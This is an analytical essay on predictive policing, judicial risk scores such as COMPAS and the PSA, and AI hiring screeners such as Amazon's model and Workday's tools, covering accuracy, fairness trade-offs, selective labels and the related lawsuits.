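The Markup (2021) examined PredPol's forecasts for 38 jurisdictions and found that they fell disproportionately on low-income, Black and Latino neighbourhoods. Its reporters couldn't judge the forecasts' accuracy, because a patrol might deter the crime that the software had predicted, and almost no department supplied records of where officers had gone. But police in Plainfield said they had never used the software to direct patrols, which made the town a good place to test its accuracy.

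Between 25 February and 18 December 2018, the software issued 23,760 forecasts for Plainfield, each naming a place, a shift and a type of crime. The reporters excluded the 129 forecasts whose locations officers happened to visit and compared the rest with crime reports, using boxes slightly larger than the company's to favor the software. Fewer than 100 forecasts matched a reported crime, a success rate below half a percent. The rate was 0.6% for robbery and aggravated assault and 0.1% for burglary.

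These rates sound worse than they are, because the software issued 80 forecasts a day while Plainfield recorded only 336 crimes of the relevant types in the period, about one a day. Even if every crime had matched one forecast, only 1.4% of the forecasts would have been right. A more informative measure is the share of crimes the software anticipated, which was 34 of 336, or 10%. The Markup judged this slightly better than throwing darts at a map, but published no figure for randomly placed boxes, so it is hard to say how much better. The company's website quoted a Plainfield sergeant on a robbery that had happened ten feet from a predicted spot, but with 80 forecasts a day, some crimes will happen near a predicted spot by chance.

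By then the company was in decline. The Los Angeles police dropped PredPol in the spring of 2020, Santa Cruz banned predictive policing that June, and Oakland followed in January 2021, according to *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*. In 2022 the police in San Ramon, California, bought the cheapest of the three levels of service Geolitica offered them. Only the most expensive included automated patrol guidance. When Geolitica closed, SoundThinking, a police technology company formerly called ShotSpotter, hired its engineers and moved its customers to SoundThinking's own patrol-management product. SoundThinking said it had not bought the crime-prediction code, but it had bought another forecasting company, HunchLab, in 2018.

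### Border Patrol and the return to individuals

Some newer American programmes single out people, as Chicago's list did. The US Border Patrol collects licence-plate camera records, and software flags vehicles whose movements look suspicious so that officers can pull them over. In *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions*, Laperruque (2026) says the Associated Press first reported this in 2025, and lists similar stops in California, Michigan, Texas and Wisconsin.

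The agency also uses financial data. Techdirt's Tim Cushing (2026) relays an investigation by the news site 404 Media into the agency's Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams. One team tipped off local police about a man driving across Montana, and the police stopped him for an obstructed licence plate and charged him with drunk driving. A government document from the court case attributed the tip to "financial activity patterns commonly associated with illicit narcotics activity". The document describes an agent reviewing databases, so it is unclear how much a model contributed. The Border Patrol defended its actions in statements to 404 Media.

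Such a system also suffers from selective labels, because officers learn what is in a car only if they stop it. Its mistakes are harder to detect than PredPol's because the official reason for a stop is something like a dirty licence plate. According to Laperruque, the real reason came out only when drivers made inquiries or cases went to court. A driver whom police search and release without disclosing the flag cannot contest it. Even officers may not know what a score is based on. Immigration officers have a tool called ELITE that scores how likely a target is to be at a given address. One officer testified in Oregon that a raid had followed an ELITE lead, but did not know what data the lead was based on.

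### Which alignment ideas fit

The idea of a faulty proxy fits PredPol well, and LaCroix applies it to arrest data. Departments wanted to know where crime would happen, but the software predicted where someone would record it. An important difference from chatbots is the source of new data. If a chatbot learns to exploit a weakness in its reward model, its developers can show its answers to people and collect new ratings, which may reveal the problem. But when patrols distort a crime record, the new data come from the same patrols.

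As with hiring scores, it isn't clear that human ratings would help, because even an experienced officer comparing two prediction maps can't see the crimes that nobody recorded. The police chief of Elgin, Illinois, wrote in a 2019 thesis that officers there doubted the software's method and thought their own experience led them to similar predictions. If they had rated the maps, they would probably have preferred the ones that matched their existing view of the town. The Los Angeles analysts spent up to two hours a day on their maps and still predicted only about half as many recorded crimes as the algorithm.

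Residents can judge other parts of the system, such as whether they want more patrols, which offences should count, and whether a vacant lot needs an officer or a street light. These are questions about values, and the people affected by the forecasts can answer them in a survey or at a council meeting. Jabri's results suggest that the choice of offences matters a great deal. Even with perfect forecasts, a department would also have to choose a rule for turning them into patrols, and that choice matters a great deal too. For the two Oakland districts in the urn simulation, a proportional rule sends 56.7% of patrols to the district with more crime, while a rule that always chooses the highest forecast sends all of them there.

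Predictive policing systems also have to be tested differently from chatbots. A red-teamer can often recognise a chatbot's harmful answer within one conversation, but a patrol map may look reasonable every day while the records behind it drift further from actual crime. *FairSense (2025)* therefore tests such systems over simulated time. In its policing example, the simulation generates all the crimes in advance and makes those near predicted hotspots more likely to be discovered. It then measures how unequally districts are over-policed as the forecasts continue. Because the simulation includes undiscovered crimes, it can reveal errors that a real department would miss, but only for a simulated city. To check a real forecast, a department would need to log where its officers went and send some of them to places the software ranked low. The Markup asked 38 departments for patrol logs, and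 only Plainfield's supplied enough data to analyse.

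## Judicial risk scores: COMPAS and pretrial assessment

Unlike PredPol's forecasts, which concerned places, a judicial risk score concerns one defendant. A judge receives the score when deciding whether to release that person before trial or how long a sentence to impose. The best-known tool of this kind in the United States is COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Tim Brennan, a statistics professor, and Dave Wells, who ran a corrections programme in Michigan, founded its maker, Northpointe, in 1989. The company now trades as equivant.

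The COMPAS questionnaire has 137 items, some answered by defendants and the rest filled in from criminal records. *Machine Bias*, a 2016 investigation by the American news organisation ProPublica, lists items on whether a parent ever went to jail, how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs, and whether the defendant agrees that "a hungry person has a right to steal". No item covers race. Most of the answers don't affect the risk score. According to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, the score uses only six inputs, and most of the other items assess a person's needs. The company keeps the exact calculation secret.

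COMPAS scores defendants from 1 to 10 and labels 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Broward County, Florida, used the tool mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Each defendant there received separate scores for the risk of a new crime, of a violent crime and of missing a court date.

Judges in Wisconsin also saw the scores at sentencing. Paul Zilly had stolen a lawnmower and some tools, and the prosecution and defence had agreed on a year in county jail. Judge James Babler looked at Zilly's scores, called them "about as bad as it could be", rejected the deal and imposed two years in state prison. Another Wisconsin judge cited a high COMPAS score when sentencing Eric Loomis to eight and a half years. Loomis appealed, and the state's Supreme Court upheld the use of COMPAS in sentencing, as The Washington Post (2016) reported.

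Brennan testified in Zilly's case that he had not designed the software for sentencing. Mark Boessenecker, a California judge who trains other judges, told ProPublica that a man who molested a child every day for a year could get a low score because he has a job, while a homeless drunk would look high-risk. Boessenecker thought the risk factors were more useful for setting probation conditions than for deciding who should go to prison. A sentence also depends on how serious the crime was, which even an accurate forecast of future arrests doesn't measure.

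### The dispute over Broward County

ProPublica obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County in 2013 and 2014 and checked which of them were arrested again within two years. It counted anyone with a medium or high score as flagged. The figures below come from the tables in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
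| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged, among those with no new arrest (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Not flagged, among those with a new arrest (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| New arrest, among those flagged (positive predictive value) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged. In its *Response to ProPublica*, equivant rejected this conclusion, arguing that a flag had about the same meaning for both groups, since roughly six in ten flagged defendants in each group were arrested again. ProPublica agreed that these rates were similar, but replied that the unfairness lay in the other four in ten, who were flagged but not arrested again.

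Both sides used the same counts. ProPublica started with the people who had no new arrest and asked how many of them COMPAS had flagged, while the company started with the flagged people and asked how many had a new arrest.

ProPublica and the company also disagreed about how accurate the predictions were. ProPublica estimated that the score correctly ranks two randomly chosen defendants by risk about 64% of the time. Only 20% of the people flagged as likely to commit a violent crime were later arrested for one. The company says independent studies have found better results, in line with the accepted standard for such tools.

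### Why both sides could be right

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) proved by simple counting that the two measures must conflict when groups have different re-arrest rates.

Suppose a tool assesses two groups of 1,000 defendants each, and 51% of the first group and 39% of the second have a new arrest. In both groups, the tool misses 35% of the people who have a new arrest, and 60% of the people it flags have one.

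In the first group, 510 people have a new arrest, and the tool flags 65% of them, or about 332. These 332 people make up 60% of everyone flagged, so the tool also flags about 221 of the 490 people with no new arrest, a false positive rate of 45%. In the second group, the tool correctly flags about 254 of the 390 people with a new arrest and wrongly flags 169 of the other 610, a false positive rate of 28%.

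Chouldechova's equation puts these steps together:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the false positive rate, and p is the share of the group with a new arrest, also called the base rate. The first fraction is the number of people with a new arrest for each person without one. PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people with a new arrest, so the second fraction is the number of wrong flags for each correct one. FNR is the false negative rate, and 1 − FNR is the share of people with a new arrest whom the tool flags. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ.

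In the real data the gap was wider, 45% against 23%, because COMPAS also missed more of the white defendants who had a new arrest. Moving the cut-off doesn't remove the gap. Chouldechova also found large differences in error rates at a cut-off of 7. When ProPublica counted only high scores as flags, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be falsely flagged.

A court could insist on equal false positive rates, but it would have to give up equality on another measure. Suppose the tool in the example still misses 35% of the people in each group who have a new arrest, and now wrongly flags 35% of those who don't. Then 66% of flagged people in the first group have a new arrest, compared with 54% in the second. A judge who knew this would have a reason to treat the same flag differently depending on the defendant's race.

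Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, reached a similar result for scores without a cut-off. Their first condition is calibration, which means that in each group, about 30% of people with a score of 30% should have a new arrest. The other two conditions are that people with a new arrest should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people without one.

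Call these averages y for people with a new arrest and x for people without. If the scores are calibrated, the average score in a group equals its base rate, so

(1 − p)x + py = p, or equivalently (1 − p)x = p(1 − y)

If x and y are the same in both groups, p must be the same too. The only exception is y = 1 and x = 0, where the tool predicts every case perfectly. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that scores can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions nearly perfect. Their result holds for any way of assigning the probabilities, so replacing the software with a panel of judges would not avoid the conflict.

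### What "be fair" leaves open

ProPublica and Northpointe could both have endorsed a written principle used to train a model to treat defendants fairly. Such a principle, like the ban on discrimination in the "helpful, honest and harmless" standard for chatbots, leaves open which definition of fairness to use. Human feedback would do little to settle that choice. A contractor can compare two answers and pick the one that seems less biased, but a false positive rate has to be calculated across thousands of decisions, after two years of arrests have been recorded.

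Which measure matters most depends partly on what happens to people who are flagged. Chouldechova considers a simple policy in which a flag leads to a longer penalty. If a flag adds ten months, ProPublica's error rates imply that Black defendants who would not have reoffended serve about two months more, on average, than white defendants who would not have reoffended. If a flag instead leads to a place in a treatment programme, the false negative rate matters more, because people wrongly labelled low-risk miss out on treatment. In Broward County, that rate was higher for white defendants.

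The cut-off also depends on values, as an employer's threshold does. Chouldechova cites estimates that failing to flag a future offender is between 2.6 and 15 or more times as harmful as flagging someone wrongly. If the ratio is 2.6, a court should flag anyone whose risk is above 28%, but if it is 15, the threshold falls to 6%, which in Broward County would have meant flagging nearly everybody. A legislature or a court has to choose and defend both the ratio and the fairness measure.

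### Missing outcomes and doubtful arrests

These calculations assume that the records show who would have reoffended, but the records don't show this for people whom the court kept in jail, a problem known as selective labels.

In a hypothetical group of 200 defendants with identical files, a judge releases 100 and detains 100, and 20 of those released are arrested again. A model built on the released group estimates a 20% risk for this kind of defendant. The true rate for all 200 would be 10% if none of the detained defendants would have been arrested again after release, and 60% if all of them would have been. The records are consistent with any rate in that range. A rate above 20% is more likely if the judge detained people for good reasons that were not in the file, such as a threat made in the courtroom. In that case, a court that followed the model would release people like those the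 judge was right to detain.

Researchers can narrow the range when cases go to judges roughly at random. A lenient judge releases some defendants whom a strict judge would have detained, and their records show what such people do when free. Angelova and colleagues (2025) used random case assignment to study judges who override a score, according to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions.

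Even for people who went free, the record shows arrests, not crimes. COMPAS is designed to predict any new misdemeanour or felony within two years, which can include driving with an expired licence. Judges deciding on release worry more about violence, but arrests for violent crime are too rare to train a model on easily. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) relays an example from Zanger-Tishler and colleagues of how badly predicting arrests can go wrong. Two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person has probably committed fewer crimes, because police there catch a larger share of them, but is also more likely to be arrested again. Adding neighbourhood to the model therefore makes it better at predicting arrests but worse at predicting crimes.

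### Does fairness cost accuracy?

Many researchers hold that fairness constraints make the public less safe. Corbett-Davies and colleagues, the main opponents of Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, made this case in 2017. On this argument, a court that has 100 jail places and wants as few new crimes as possible should hold the 100 people with the highest risk. A fairness rule that changes this list might release someone with a 60% risk and hold someone with a 45% risk instead, which adds 0.15 expected crimes.

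Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that the percentages are chances of arrest. Suppose police catch offenders from one group 1.3 times as often as equally active offenders from the other. A 60% chance of arrest in the first group then reflects the same behaviour as a 46% chance in the second, so the swap loses almost nothing. They conclude that a constrained model can predict arrests less accurately while predicting crime just as well, or perhaps better.

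The logic is sound, but their experiments support it only in part. They trained models on the Broward data under two fairness rules and compared them with an unconstrained model. They also corrected an error in ProPublica's data that had inflated the share of people with a new arrest. In their test sample of 1,244 people, about 42% of Black defendants and 29% of everyone else had a new arrest, so the difference in base rates that causes the conflict remains.

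Their first rule, demographic parity, required the model to label equal shares of each group low-risk. Accuracy fell from 76% to about 53% for Black defendants and from 82% to 78% for others. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai don't regard this as a real loss, because they distrust the arrest data. However, their appendix shows that the model met the rule by labelling almost everyone low-risk (607 of 621 Black defendants and 614 of 623 others). A court could get almost the same result by not using the tool. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai would accept that, but it hardly shows that a useful score can be made fair without a real loss.

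The second rule, equalised odds, requires equal error rates in both groups, and here the article's case is stronger. In the test sample, wrongful flags fell from 141 to 39, while missed arrests rose from 151 to 261. (The article calls these missed arrests false positives because it counts "low risk" as the positive label.) Total errors rose only from 292 to 300, so the loss of accuracy was indeed tiny, but the mix of errors changed a great deal. If a missed arrest is 2.6 times as harmful as a wrongful flag, the lowest of the estimates Chouldechova cites, total harm rises by about a third. The model also did not fully equalise error rates, since it missed 51% of new arrests among Black defendants and 72% among others.

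Cofone and Khern-am-nuai can answer that many of the extra misses were minor offences, or arrests that police would not have made in a white neighbourhood. Settling this would require knowing how biased the arrests are, and they acknowledge that a fairness constraint might correct too much or too little. They estimate that Black defendants' scores are 12% to 19% higher than those of similar people, but this estimate compares scores rather than comparing arrests with crimes. They say they controlled for criminal history, yet their list of variables does not include the number of past arrests, which Corbett-Davies and colleagues use to explain the gap.

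They also write that no reliable data exist on who commits crimes. That undermines confident claims about whether fairness makes the public less safe. The bias surely differs between offences. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai suggest leaving drug arrests out of these predictions because those arrests are so racially skewed, and this seems a better first step than forcing all the scores to match.

### What judges do with a score

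A score affects a defendant only through a judge's decision. Kentucky's HB 463 made pretrial risk assessment mandatory. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite a 2018 study by Megan Stevenson, who found that missed court dates and pretrial crime rose afterwards. Before the law, courts were about 8 percentage points more likely to detain rural defendants than urban and suburban ones. That gap shrank and then reversed, partly because rural areas responded more strongly to the law. Outside rural areas, the share of defendants released fell from about 70% in January 2010 to 55% in January 2016. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai blame the choice of re-arrest as the outcome to predict, but that doesn't easily explain why one law had such different effects in different places. Judges' own responses probably mattered at least as much.

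Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied sentencing in Virginia, where judges followed the risk tool at first but relied on it less over time. If judges had followed it strictly, defendants would have been much less likely to go to prison, but reoffending would have risen slightly and young defendants would have received relatively longer sentences. In practice, defendants younger than 23 received sentences almost 30% shorter than those of older defendants at the same risk level. Black defendants received sentences 12% to 24% longer than those of white defendants with the same score. Leniency towards the young looks like a value that the score left out. A legitimate reason for the racial difference is much harder to find, and a court can't easily allow one kind of departure from the score without allowing the other.

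Comparisons like these don't show what the judges would have done without a score. According to *Man and machine*, the first randomised field trial on that question took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. It tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a simpler tool than COMPAS that dozens of American jurisdictions use. The PSA uses a person's age and eight facts about their criminal record to score the risks of missing court and of new crime, each from 1 to 6, and to give a yes-or-no flag for violence. A second formula, which each jurisdiction adjusts to its own priorities, turns the scores and the flag into a recommendation.

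*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) reports that judges in Dane County received the PSA for some cases and not for others over 30 months between 2017 and 2019. A court employee numbered the cases in the order they arrived, which made the assignment essentially random, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). The judge chose between cash bail, which the defendant must deposit to go free, and a signature bond, which requires no deposit. The judge could follow, modify or ignore the PSA's recommendation.

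Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) showed in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* how such a trial can overcome the problem of selective labels, which is that nobody knows how many people given cash bail would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. Because cases are randomly assigned, each arm should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Suppose each arm has 1,000 cases. Without the PSA, the judge gives signature bonds to 600 people who stay out of trouble and 150 who don't. With the PSA, the figures are 610 and 150. Since ten more people who stay out of trouble got signature bonds with the PSA, about ten fewer got cash bail unnecessarily. The researchers can therefore estimate the change in errors without knowing the total number of errors in either arm.

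The interim data covered 1,891 first arrests. Without the PSA, the judge's decision differed from what the PSA would have recommended in 30% of cases. With it, disagreement fell by 5.6 percentage points, to about 25%. When they disagreed, the PSA's recommendation was usually harsher than the judge's decision. The share of people who got cash bail barely changed, from 25.2% without the PSA to 25.6% with it, so the PSA changed who got cash bail more than how many people got it.

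Ben-Michael and colleagues found that giving the judge the PSA's recommendations made no statistically significant difference to the judge's error rate for missed court dates, new crime or new violent crime, and their estimates were fairly precise. They also did not find that the judge was overriding correct recommendations. They estimated that the PSA deciding alone would have imposed unnecessary cash bail on considerably more people than the judge did. A large language model deciding alone also did worse than the judge. These comparisons of overall error treat unnecessary bail and a missed offence as equally bad, so a court with other priorities might rank the tool and the judge differently.

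Results from one county can't establish how judges in general respond to a score. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* reassigned the Dane County cases to simulated judges to study how much judges' biases could shift the estimated effect. A newer trial in four Utah counties supports this caution. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, analyse 9,855 first arrests there. Utah judges made the first decision on bail from paper files without a hearing, and their decisions were much harsher than the PSA's recommendations. In 52.7% of the cases without a score, the judge set cash bail although the PSA would have recommended release. With the score, that figure was 46.1%, and the share of all defendants released without bail rose from about 18% to 24%.

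The same instrument's recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions in Wisconsin and more lenient than the judges' decisions in Utah. In both places, judges who received the recommendations moved somewhat towards them but still disagreed with many.

Imai and colleagues also question whether a risk score is the right thing to give a judge. The score estimates what a defendant will do if released without bail. Suppose two defendants each have a 40% risk of a new arrest, and bail would cut the first one's risk to 10% but leave the second one's unchanged. Their scores are identical, though bail would make a difference only for the first. For some defendants, bail may make a new arrest more likely. A judge needs to know how much difference bail would make and how bad it is to jail someone who would have been harmless. Imai and colleagues propose a way to include both, though someone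 still has to put numbers on the harms.

### Can judges and scores correct each other?

Courts often defend risk scores by saying that a human makes the final decision. Wisconsin argued in the Loomis case that judges could weigh the score alongside other factors. The Dane County trial gives this some support, because the judge avoided many unnecessary bail decisions that the PSA alone would have made. But the judge did about as well without the PSA, so the trial is stronger evidence that a person can limit the harm from a tool than that the two improve each other.

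Utah is the better place to look for a score that corrects human error. The Public Safety Assessment led harsh judges to release more people, and if most of those people stayed out of trouble, it spared them unnecessary bail. The raw arrest figures can't show whether this happened, because the people judges released differ from those who got cash bail.

Judges also learn from selective labels, because they never find out which of the people they detained would have caused no trouble if released. Employers have the same problem with rejected applicants. This makes it hard for a judge to notice when a score is too high, particularly when the formula is secret.

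In Zilly's case, Judge Babler took the score at face value, although he was supposed to keep it in proportion. On appeal, a public defender called Brennan as a witness, and Brennan said he disliked the idea of COMPAS being the only evidence for a decision. Babler then cut the sentence from two years to 18 months, which he said he would probably have given without the score.

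## Candidate screening tools: Amazon's recruiting model and the Workday lawsuit

Unlike a judge, who has to decide about every defendant, a recruiter may never open most of the applications for a job. In 2024, people submitted more than 356 million applications through hiring software from Workday, an American company, and employers made more than 27 million offers through it. Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) takes these figures from plaintiffs suing the company. That is about one offer for every 13 applications, which gives employers a strong reason to let software do some of the sorting.

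### Copying past recruiters

To build a screening model, engineers turn each past application into features, such as years of experience, degrees and the presence of particular words. They then pick a label, the recorded outcome the model will learn to predict. Whether someone was hired is a convenient label because the company has it for every past applicant, but it records only what recruiters did. A good performance rating is closer to what the employer wants to know, although it is a manager's opinion and exists only for people who got the job. The software ranks new applicants by their estimated chance of the chosen outcome, and the recruiter reads down the list to a cut-off.

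Suppose a company's recruiters used to call 30% of the men and 20% of the women with similar files, though both would have done the job equally well. A model trained to predict those calls will give each of these men a score of 0.30 and each of the women 0.20, provided something in the file reveals their sex. These scores are calibrated and fit the records as well as any scores could. If the company now calls everyone above 0.25, it will call all of these men and none of the women, a wider gap than the recruiters' own bias produced.

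More data or a better algorithm would not help, because the model already reproduces the recruiters' decisions accurately and the error is in the label. The cut-off then makes the error worse, much as always patrolling the top-ranked district turns a small difference in recorded crime into a complete one.

### Amazon's experiment

Amazon began building a candidate screening tool in 2014. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) is a Reuters report based on interviews with five people familiar with the work. A team in Edinburgh that grew to about a dozen people built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and trained them to recognise some 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The tool rated applicants from one to five stars. One of the people interviewed said the company wanted to feed in 100 résumés, get back the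 top five and hire those candidates.

The models learned from résumés that Amazon had received over ten years, mostly from men. By 2015 the company had realised that the system was not rating applicants for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. It penalised résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and marked down graduates of two women's colleges. It gave little weight to common programming skills, as one would expect, because a skill that nearly every applicant lists doesn't help distinguish successful applicants from the rest. It favoured verbs that male engineers used more often, such as "executed" and "captured".

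Amazon's engineers made the models neutral to the terms they had found, but this did not guarantee that the models would not discriminate in other ways. The system also often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and Dastin's sources described its results as almost random. A model can be poor at finding good engineers and still consistently rank résumés higher when they look like men's. Executives lost hope in the project, and Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017. It kept a much reduced version of the system for chores such as removing duplicate profiles.

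How much harm the system did is unclear. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. The article's anonymous sources said recruiters never relied on the rankings alone. The article does not report how many stars an applicant lost for the word "women's", but its account of the mechanism is still convincing, because a model trained on such records would behave this way. In *Why Amazon’s Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, a commentary for the American Civil Liberties Union, Goodman argues that software looking for résumés like those in its training data is virtually certain to reproduce the existing workforce.

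### How other features replace a deleted one

Deleting an applicant's sex, or the word "women's", from the file removes one clue among thousands. In an applicant pool that is 20% women, the odds that a given résumé is a woman's are 1 to 4. If a certain hobby appears twice as often on women's résumés as on men's, a résumé that mentions it has odds of 2 to 4. Five such clues, if they are independent of one another, multiply the original odds by 32, which makes them 8 to 1, or an 89% chance that the résumé is a woman's.

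A screening model doesn't need to calculate this probability. If past recruiters passed over people with those clues, training gives each clue a small negative weight, and together the weights lower an applicant's score as the deleted word would have. Removing every feature that correlates with sex, race or age is not practical either, because some are also useful for judging applicants. A graduation year, for example, reveals an applicant's age but also helps to show how much experience they could have.

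Derek Mobley, the first plaintiff against Workday, is a Black man over 40. His résumé lists a 1995 degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men, so a reader can infer his race, sex and approximate age. Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that another plaintiff alleges hiring tools can treat gaps in employment as a sign of illness, and that the judge allowed this claim to proceed in June 2026. Such a model couldn't distinguish a gap caused by illness from two years spent looking after a parent, and would give both applicants lower scores.

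### The four-fifths rule

Investigators can look for discrimination without knowing which features cause it. One method is a rule of thumb that US federal agencies adopted in 1978. Investigators divide each group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate, and a result below four fifths, or 0.8, generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. Suppose 1,000 men and 500 women apply, and a tool passes 300 of the men and 100 of the women. The rates are 30% and 20%, so the ratio is 0.67, which is below the threshold. The tool would have had to pass 120 women to reach 0.8.

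The ratio doesn't depend on sample size. If ten men and ten women apply and the tool advances three men and two women, the ratio is again 0.67, but one more woman would close the gap. With 10,000 applicants of each sex and rates of 30% and 25%, the ratio is 0.83, so the tool passes the test. But a gap that large would almost never arise by chance, and 500 more women would have advanced at the men's rate. A hiring process can also fail the test even if each stage passes, since three successive stages with a ratio of 0.85 each give an overall ratio of 0.61.

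The rule also doesn't measure who could do the job. A lottery would usually pass it, and so would a tool that chose the strongest male candidates and the weakest female candidates at equal rates. The rule is a looser form of demographic parity, which Cofone and Khern-am-nuai imposed on the Broward County data. A tool that lets nearly everybody through will also satisfy it. If a tool passes 99% of men and 96% of women, the ratio is 0.97, which easily meets the rule, but women are four times as likely to be rejected. Passing the test doesn't guarantee that an employer will win in court, and an employer that fails it can still defend its method as job-related and necessary for the business.

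### New York's audits and Colorado's postponed law

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated tool to screen people for jobs or promotions unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates the same ratio, comparing selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. Employers must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and continue to use the tool. Audits need not cover age or disability.

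*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The others did not necessarily break the law, because it applies only when a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. Outsiders cannot distinguish an employer that is hiding a bad audit from one that believes the law does not apply or one that uses no tool.

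The fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), but they deter only if someone looks for violations. In December 2025, the New York state comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases in the same group.

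Colorado passed a broader law in May 2024 that, like the EU's AI Act, singles out hiring as a high-risk use. The 2024 text required developers and employers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems. Employers also had to assess the effects of their tools and give rejected applicants the reasons, a chance to correct wrong data and an appeal, with human review where feasible. None of this had taken effect by August 2025, when legislators moved the starting date from February to 30 June 2026 to give themselves time to rework the law. Mills reports a simpler rule in Connecticut, where employers have not been able to use AI as a defence against discrimination claims since October 2026.

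### Mobley v. Workday

The most important American court case on these tools, Mobley v. Workday, relies on anti-discrimination laws that are much older than the tools. Mobley sued Workday in February 2023, after more than 100 unsuccessful applications to companies that used its software. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. Mobley alleges that Workday's tools disproportionately reject applicants who are Black, over 40 or disabled. Later plaintiffs added claims of sex discrimination.

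Workday did not employ Mobley or turn him down in its own name, so the court first had to decide whether he could sue it. US discrimination law covers employers and "any agent" of an employer. In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (July 2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted the theory that Workday was such an agent, because employers had allegedly handed it a traditional part of hiring, rejecting some candidates and recommending others. Lin contrasted this with an employer using a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birth date and drop everyone over 40, where the spreadsheet's maker has no part in the decision.

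Lin also asked Workday to consider a vendor that designs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges without the employers' knowledge. The employers have not discriminated intentionally, so if the law doesn't cover the vendor either, nobody is liable for intentional discrimination. Lin thought Congress had included agents in the law to close this kind of gap. The order dismissed the claim that Workday itself had intended to discriminate, which left claims of disparate impact. These concern practices that look neutral but harm a protected group more than others, and they don't require proof of intent.

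In May 2025 the same court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) let people aged 40 and over join the age claim. The order covers applicants since September 2020 whom Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend, if the employer received that result or the software rejected them automatically. Workday said employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in that period. Its Candidate Skills Match feature extracts skills from a job posting and an application and rates the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Lin reasoned that a "low" rating could amount to a denied recommendation even if a person made the final decision.

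Workday and the plaintiffs disagree about whether its tools have the same fault as Amazon's. The plaintiffs allege that the tools learn from employers' existing workforces. Workday denies this. It told Fortune (2025) that its AI only compares the qualifications in an application with those the employer has asked for, and is not trained to use or identify race, age or disability. A tool that only makes this comparison would not learn from past hires. It could still disadvantage people who describe the same skill in different words, and it would carry over any bias in the employer's requirements. Only the results for a large number of applicants could show whether it disadvantages people in these ways.

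The plaintiffs have had trouble getting those results. Workday says publicly that it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups, according to The American Bazaar. But in May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that the company did not have to hand over its bias-testing data, because its lawyers had curated the data to give legal advice. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, reports that the plaintiffs also could not obtain customers' applicant data from Workday, because the court was not persuaded that Workday controlled it. ProPublica could compare COMPAS scores with arrests because it had obtained the records of thousands of named defendants, but no similar records are publicly available for private hiring.

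In its latest filings, on 10 November 2026, Workday opposed the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes and asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and says there is no evidence that its AI scored the great majority of those who joined. The three features at issue came from two companies that trained them on different data, and each customer chooses whether to switch them on. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data did not include it.

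According to the filings, the plaintiffs also report rejection or silence from both the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and the nearly 500 that had not. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because almost all applications fail. If a tool halved an older applicant's chance of an offer from 4% to 2%, the share of applications ending in rejection or silence would rise only from 96% to 98%. Mobley's record is weak evidence for the same reason. With a one-in-13 chance of success per application, about one person in 3,000 who sent 100 applications would fail every time through bad luck alone, and the chance varies a great deal between applicants.

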